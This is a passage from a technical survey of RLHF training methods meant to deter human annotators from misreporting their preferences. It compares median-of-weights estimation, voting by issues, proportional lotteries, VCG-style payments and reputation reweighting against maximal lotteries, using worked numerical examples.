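| Strict participation | no | yes | no | no |
| Always selects a Condorcet winner | yes | no | yes | no |

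## Training methods designed for strategic annotators

A ranking doesn't show how much an annotator cares, and a voting rule doesn't take into account who the annotators are. Several proposed training methods use such information to discourage lying. They estimate each annotator's strength of preference, charge for influence, or reward a good record. Little has been published on combining these methods with a maximal lottery, so the analysis of such combinations below, including its examples, does not come from the literature.

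### One annotator who exaggerates

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes each response by d features, such as its length or tone. Each of k annotators has a weight for every feature, and a response's reward to an annotator is the weighted sum of its features. The developer knows the features but not the weights. Each annotator labels n fixed pairs of responses. Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, so an annotator picks the higher-reward response more reliably when the difference in reward is larger. An annotator lies by labeling as if they had different weights. An annotator's utility is the expected reward of the trained model's responses, and the developer wants to maximize social welfare, which is the annotators' average utility.

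In their simplest example, response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). Annotator 1 has weights (1, 0) and annotator 2 has (0, 1). Response a is worth 1/2 to each of them, while b is worth 3/4 to annotator 1 and nothing to annotator 2. A method that maximizes total reward therefore picks a. If annotator 1 instead reports (1, −1), their reported value for a is zero. The reported total for a falls from 1 to 1/2, so the method picks b, which has a total of 3/4. Annotator 1's true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

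The liar, annotator 1, prefers b under both the true and the false weights and only exaggerates how strongly. The exaggeration would not change a maximal lottery computed from rankings, since each response has one supporter either way, but it would change one computed from repeated noisy labels. With honest labels, annotator 1 picks b 56% of the time and annotator 2 picks a 62% of the time, so a gets 53% of all labels and wins. After the lie, annotator 1 picks b 68% of the time, and b wins with 53%. Reducing each annotator's repeated labels on a pair to one vote would prevent this.

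One annotator's exaggeration can also reduce welfare to almost nothing. Suppose all annotators but one care only about the first feature, and the last cares only about the second. Response a has a lot of the first feature. Response b has a little of the second and a lot of a third feature that nobody cares about. If the last annotator claims to care intensely about the third feature, a method that adds up rewards returns b. The other annotators then lose almost all the welfare a would have given them, for a tiny gain to the last annotator. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that welfare can fall arbitrarily close to zero in this way under an existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare. Under a maximal lottery based on rankings, the last annotator has only one vote, so a wins if there are at least three annotators.

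### The price of ruling out every lie

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. Their proof gives every response its own feature, so the assumption of linear rewards no longer restricts preferences. Each annotator values their favourite at 1, their second choice just below 1, and everything else at almost 0.

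Suppose the k annotators have k different favourites but share the same second choice, which is worth almost 1 to each of them. A dictatorship, random or not, returns somebody's favourite, which is worth 1 to one annotator and almost nothing to the others. With 100 annotators, this achieves about 1% of the possible welfare. Strategyproof rules that choose between two fixed responses do no better, because when there are many potential compromises, the right one is usually not among the two.

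The proof is less secure for randomized methods. It relies on Gibbard's theorem about strong strategyproofness, but its construction rules out profitable lies only for the particular utilities it assigns. Lederer's results for restricted utilities show that this difference can matter, but also suggest that it matters little when annotators find their top two responses almost equally good, as they do here.

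A maximal lottery does well in this profile. It always returns the shared second choice, which beats every favourite by k − 1 votes to 1. With four or more annotators, no single annotator can gain by misreporting. But the lottery has no general welfare guarantee. If 51 annotators slightly prefer one of two responses and 49 strongly prefer the other, it returns the response the 51 prefer.

### Taking the median of annotators' weights

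To avoid the 1/k bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the situations their method has to handle. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each annotator's labels to estimate the weights behind them.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights the annotator reported. The region shrinks as the annotator labels more pairs.
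3. Pick one point from each region and take the median weight for each feature separately. Repeating this for all possible picks gives a set of median weights.
4. For each policy, find the lowest expected reward under any weights in this set. Return the policy for which this lowest reward is highest.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration because it depends on which side of it a report falls, not on how far away the report is. Suppose five annotators give a feature weights of −3, −1, −0.5, 0.2 and 2. If the fourth annotator reports 10 instead of 0.2, the mean rises from −0.46 to 1.5, and a model trained on the mean would start to favour the feature. The median stays at −0.5. The fourth annotator can move the median only by reporting less than −0.5, which makes the median more negative.

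Taking the median weight for each feature protects each one separately, so the algorithm also needs a model that can adjust each feature independently. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the average feature values the model can achieve form a box. The best policy then pushes each feature to its maximum or minimum, depending only on the sign of that feature's median weight, which amounts to a majority vote among annotators on each feature. If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, no annotator could gain by lying.

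Real responses may not allow this. For a single prompt with finitely many responses, a box with ten features needs at least 1,024 responses, one for each corner. When features trade off against each other, an annotator can manipulate the median. Take the responses a and b from the first example and three annotators with weights (1, 0.4), (0.7, 1) and (0.5, 0.3). Under the median weights, (0.7, 0.4), a scores 0.55 and b scores 0.525. If the first annotator reports (1, 0), the median becomes (0.7, 0.3), a's score falls to 0.5, and b wins, which raises the first annotator's utility from 0.70 to 0.75.

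Even with a box, the guarantee is only approximate, because estimation errors can flip the sign of a median. With high probability, the gain from lying is at most a constant times κ√(d/n), ignoring a logarithmic term. The factor κ is large if the annotator's pairs reveal little about some policy the model could adopt. Every such policy matters because a lie could lead the model to any of them, whereas similar guarantees usually depend only on how well the data cover the best policy. To halve the bound, each annotator has to label four times as many pairs.

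The bound on lost welfare has one part proportional to √(d/k) and another proportional to k√(d/n). Doubling the number of annotators shrinks the first part, but each annotator must then label four times as many pairs to keep the second from growing. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method converges to the optimal policy as annotators and samples increase. In the preprint, this conclusion relies on a lemma that the median of the annotators' weights approaches their mean, which is false for skewed distributions. If 60% of annotators give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it 2, the median is −1 and the mean is 0.2, however many annotators there are. The algorithm then provides as little of the feature as possible, even though providing as much as possible would maximize welfare.

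Running Nash training on the median weights would just return the policy with the highest reward, because those weights define a single reward and so there are no cycles. This would lose the advantages of the maximal lottery, such as never returning a response that everyone ranks below another one. For example, suppose a medical answer can include a dosage, a warning and a referral. Each of three annotators gives two of these a weight of 1 and the third a weight of −3, and each dislikes a different one. All three median weights are 1, so the model includes everything, which is worth −1 to every annotator. An answer with none of the three is worth 0 to each, so every annotator prefers it.

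### Strategyproofness through algorithmic impact

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume linear rewards but leave aside how to estimate them. They summarize the behaviour of a model that chooses between two options by its impact, a list with one number per feature. To calculate the impact, they subtract the second option's features from the first's, multiply the result by the probability of choosing the first option minus 1/2, and average over all decisions. An annotator's welfare, relative to choosing at random, is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the annotator's weight for that feature. Welfare is therefore linear in the impact, although not in the model's parameters.

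This means that older results about strategyproof rules apply. A method is strategyproof if and only if the other annotators' reports determine a menu of impacts for each annotator and the method always selects that annotator's favourite from the menu. This result is general but doesn't list the possible methods, and Wojtowicz and colleagues identify one explicit family, voting by issues. Annotators vote on each decision, and they have no reason to vote falsely because gaining a vote never makes an option less likely and a vote on one decision doesn't affect any other.

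The main example is random dictatorship, which chooses each option with a probability equal to its share of the votes. The developer doesn't need a separate model for each annotator, because one set of parameters can reproduce the rule's average effect on everyone, or come arbitrarily close. In the worst case, the loss of welfare is unbounded, because a few annotators may care intensely about something that most others mildly oppose. The loss was limited in four data sets of real choices, including one with 2,387 annotators who judged language model responses. These tests used preferences fitted to the data and did not include annotators who misreported their preferences.

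One of their results seems to conflict with the Borda equivalence. If labels contain no randomness and the model is later given the same pairs as often as in training, ordinary RLHF is a form of voting by issues and therefore strategyproof. The two results assume different uses of the reward. When the model chooses within pairs, an annotator who buries a below c makes it choose a over b less often but c over a more often, and is worse off over all pairs together. Standard RLHF goes on to train the model towards the responses with the highest reward, so c may hardly ever appear, and burying a then does the annotator little harm.

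With two responses, a maximal lottery is a majority vote, so a model that only chooses between two drafts could use it for every pair and remain strategyproof. With three or more responses, votes on different pairs interact, and the method is no longer strategyproof.

A developer could also use random dictatorship with some probability and the maximal lottery otherwise. In the cycle with 5,000 annotators, an annotator who values b at 1, c at 0.5 and a at 0 would gain 0.0002 under the lottery by reporting c, a, b, but lose 0.0001 under random dictatorship. To deter this lie, the developer would have to use random dictatorship at least two thirds of the time, and a Condorcet winner with few first places would then win only about a third of the time. Annotators would still lose nothing under random dictatorship from lies that keep their favourite in first place, such as burying a rival.

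### Limiting what a lying group can achieve

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes a method that limits how much annotators can gain by lying but does not rule out a gain. For each response, the method finds the lowest win rate against any rival, and the policy gives the response a probability proportional to that rate. The rate is at least the share of annotators who rank the response first, because they prefer it to every rival. If a share w of annotators ranks a response first and they all lie together, its probability can't exceed (w + 1)/2.

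Maximal lotteries have no such limit. The paper gives a profile with three groups of almost equal size in which one group can raise its favourite's probability from 0 to nearly 1 by lying about the other two responses. The next table shows a smaller example, using the earlier profile in which two annotators rank a, b, c, two rank c, b, a, and one ranks b, a, c. Here supporters of a bury b by ranking it below c.

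| Liars | p(a) under the proportional method | p(a) under the maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The paper defines a group's utility as the probability of its top choice, which values the favourite at 1 and everything else at 0. Sure gains and PC gains depend on the whole ranking. In the five-annotator medical cycle, the proportional method gives a, b and c probabilities of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. If an annotator who ranks b, c, a reports c, b, a, each response gets 1/3. The annotator loses by the paper's measure because b becomes less likely. Under the PC comparison, the truthful and misreported outcomes tie. If a is worth 0 and c is worth more than half as much as b, the misreport raises the annotator's expected utility. The paper's measure also doesn't count sure gains that leave the favourite's probability unchanged, such as moving probability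 from the third choice to the second.

In the film test described earlier, the average gain from lying was about 0.0009 under one version of the method, less than a tenth of the gain under Nash learning. The basic version beat a randomly chosen film in 60% of comparisons, compared with 77% for Nash learning.

The paper proves that no rule can guarantee every group some share of the probability and also always select a Condorcet winner. If 51% of annotators prefer one of two responses, a maximal lottery never selects the other. A developer could use the proportional method with probability q and the maximal lottery otherwise. A Condorcet winner would then no longer be certain to win, and the limit on a lying group would rise to 1 − q(1 − w)/2.

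### Charging for influence

Charging participants can also discourage lying. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the loss their report causes the others. Participants can still change the outcome by exaggerating, but the extra charge is at least as large as the benefit.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, adapt this idea to annotators who report how probability should be divided among the answers. They first show that an annotator can gain by lying when there are no charges. In their example, one annotator wants the first of two answers to have 60% probability, and the others want 20%. The rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer and rescales these to sum to 1, so honest reports give the first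 answer 1/3. The annotator who wants 60% can get exactly that by reporting 13/15.

Park and colleagues' mechanism picks the distribution with the smallest total distance from all the reports and adds a VCG-style charge, so that annotators do best by reporting honestly. The developer has to know how annotators measure distance from their own opinion and how much money that distance is worth to them. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charge through taxes, or a company could do so through its payments to annotators.

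*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as hospitals, that share one fine-tuned model. Each group reports its size and a reward model. Without payments, a group can usually gain by lying, for example by understating how much it values its least favourite response. A VCG-style payment makes it optimal to report both size and rewards truthfully. A group with w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its rewards if training uses a reward model that differs from the group's report by at most ε on any response.

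Computing the payments exactly takes one extra training run per group. In tests with Llama 2 models, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humour. A group that exaggerated its preferences got a model it liked better, but the payment cancelled the benefit. The tests covered only two simple kinds of lie.

*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) introduces MOSAIC, an auction for advertisers who want to influence a chatbot's replies. MOSAIC generates several candidate replies and draws one of them, favouring replies that advertisers value and that are likely under the original model. VCG payments would be unreliable because they require the exact best outcome, which is too hard to compute. MOSAIC uses a different payment formula, under which advertisers do best by reporting honestly however few candidates it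 generates. It requires each advertiser's monetary value for every candidate, but no access to the model's weights.

Payments cannot ensure that annotators report truthfully under a maximal lottery. In the five-annotator medical cycle, one annotator raised the probabilities of b and c from 1/5 to 1/3 each by reporting c, b, a instead of b, c, a. We hold the other four reports fixed and assume that reporting c, b, a costs this annotator F more than reporting b, c, a, and that a is worth 0 to them.

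- An annotator who truly ranks b, c, a, with b worth 1 and c worth t, stays honest only if F is at least 2(1 + t)/15.
- An annotator who truly ranks c, b, a, with c worth 1 and b worth s, stays honest only if F is at most 2(1 + s)/15.

If t is 0.9 and s is 0.1, F would have to be at least 0.25 and at most 0.15, so no value of F works. Making the fee depend on reported utilities as well doesn't help, because the same two conditions would still apply to these two annotators. The developer could instead maximize total value and use VCG payments, but then a Condorcet winner might lose.

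### Reweighting annotators over time

*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) proposes rewarding annotators with influence instead of money. In each period, annotators report the probability that the first of two responses is better. The developer later observes which response customers preferred and multiplies each annotator's weight by 1 minus a small multiple of their average squared error. An annotator who believes the probability is q and reports r expects a squared error of (r − q)² plus an amount they cannot affect, so they expect to keep the most weight by reporting q. Over T periods, the method's total squared error exceeds the best annotator's by at most order √T, so the average gap per period shrinks to zero as T grows.

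The developer has to track annotators over time and observe a later verdict to judge them by. The method also assumes that annotators want weight for its own sake. Under this assumption, Hao and Duan find that a median rule gives annotators a reason to lie, because each wants their own report to be the median and so all of them converge on some common number. Annotators who care about the model's answers could build up weight through honest reports and then use it for a lie. In the last period, they would lose nothing by doing so. The method also suits predictions better than disagreements about values. If 70% of customers prefer one response, a report of 0.7 preserves the most weight, even for an annotator who prefers the other.

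A developer could use such weights in a maximal lottery by multiplying each annotator's contribution to the majority margins by their weight. If the weights are fixed in advance, annotators still cannot make a PC gain by abstaining, because the proof of the participation theorem also works with weighted sums. But a Condorcet winner is no longer protected against a single annotator who misreports, since an annotator with a weight of 200 has the same power as the bloc of 200 that buried the hedged answer in the earlier example with 1,000 annotators.
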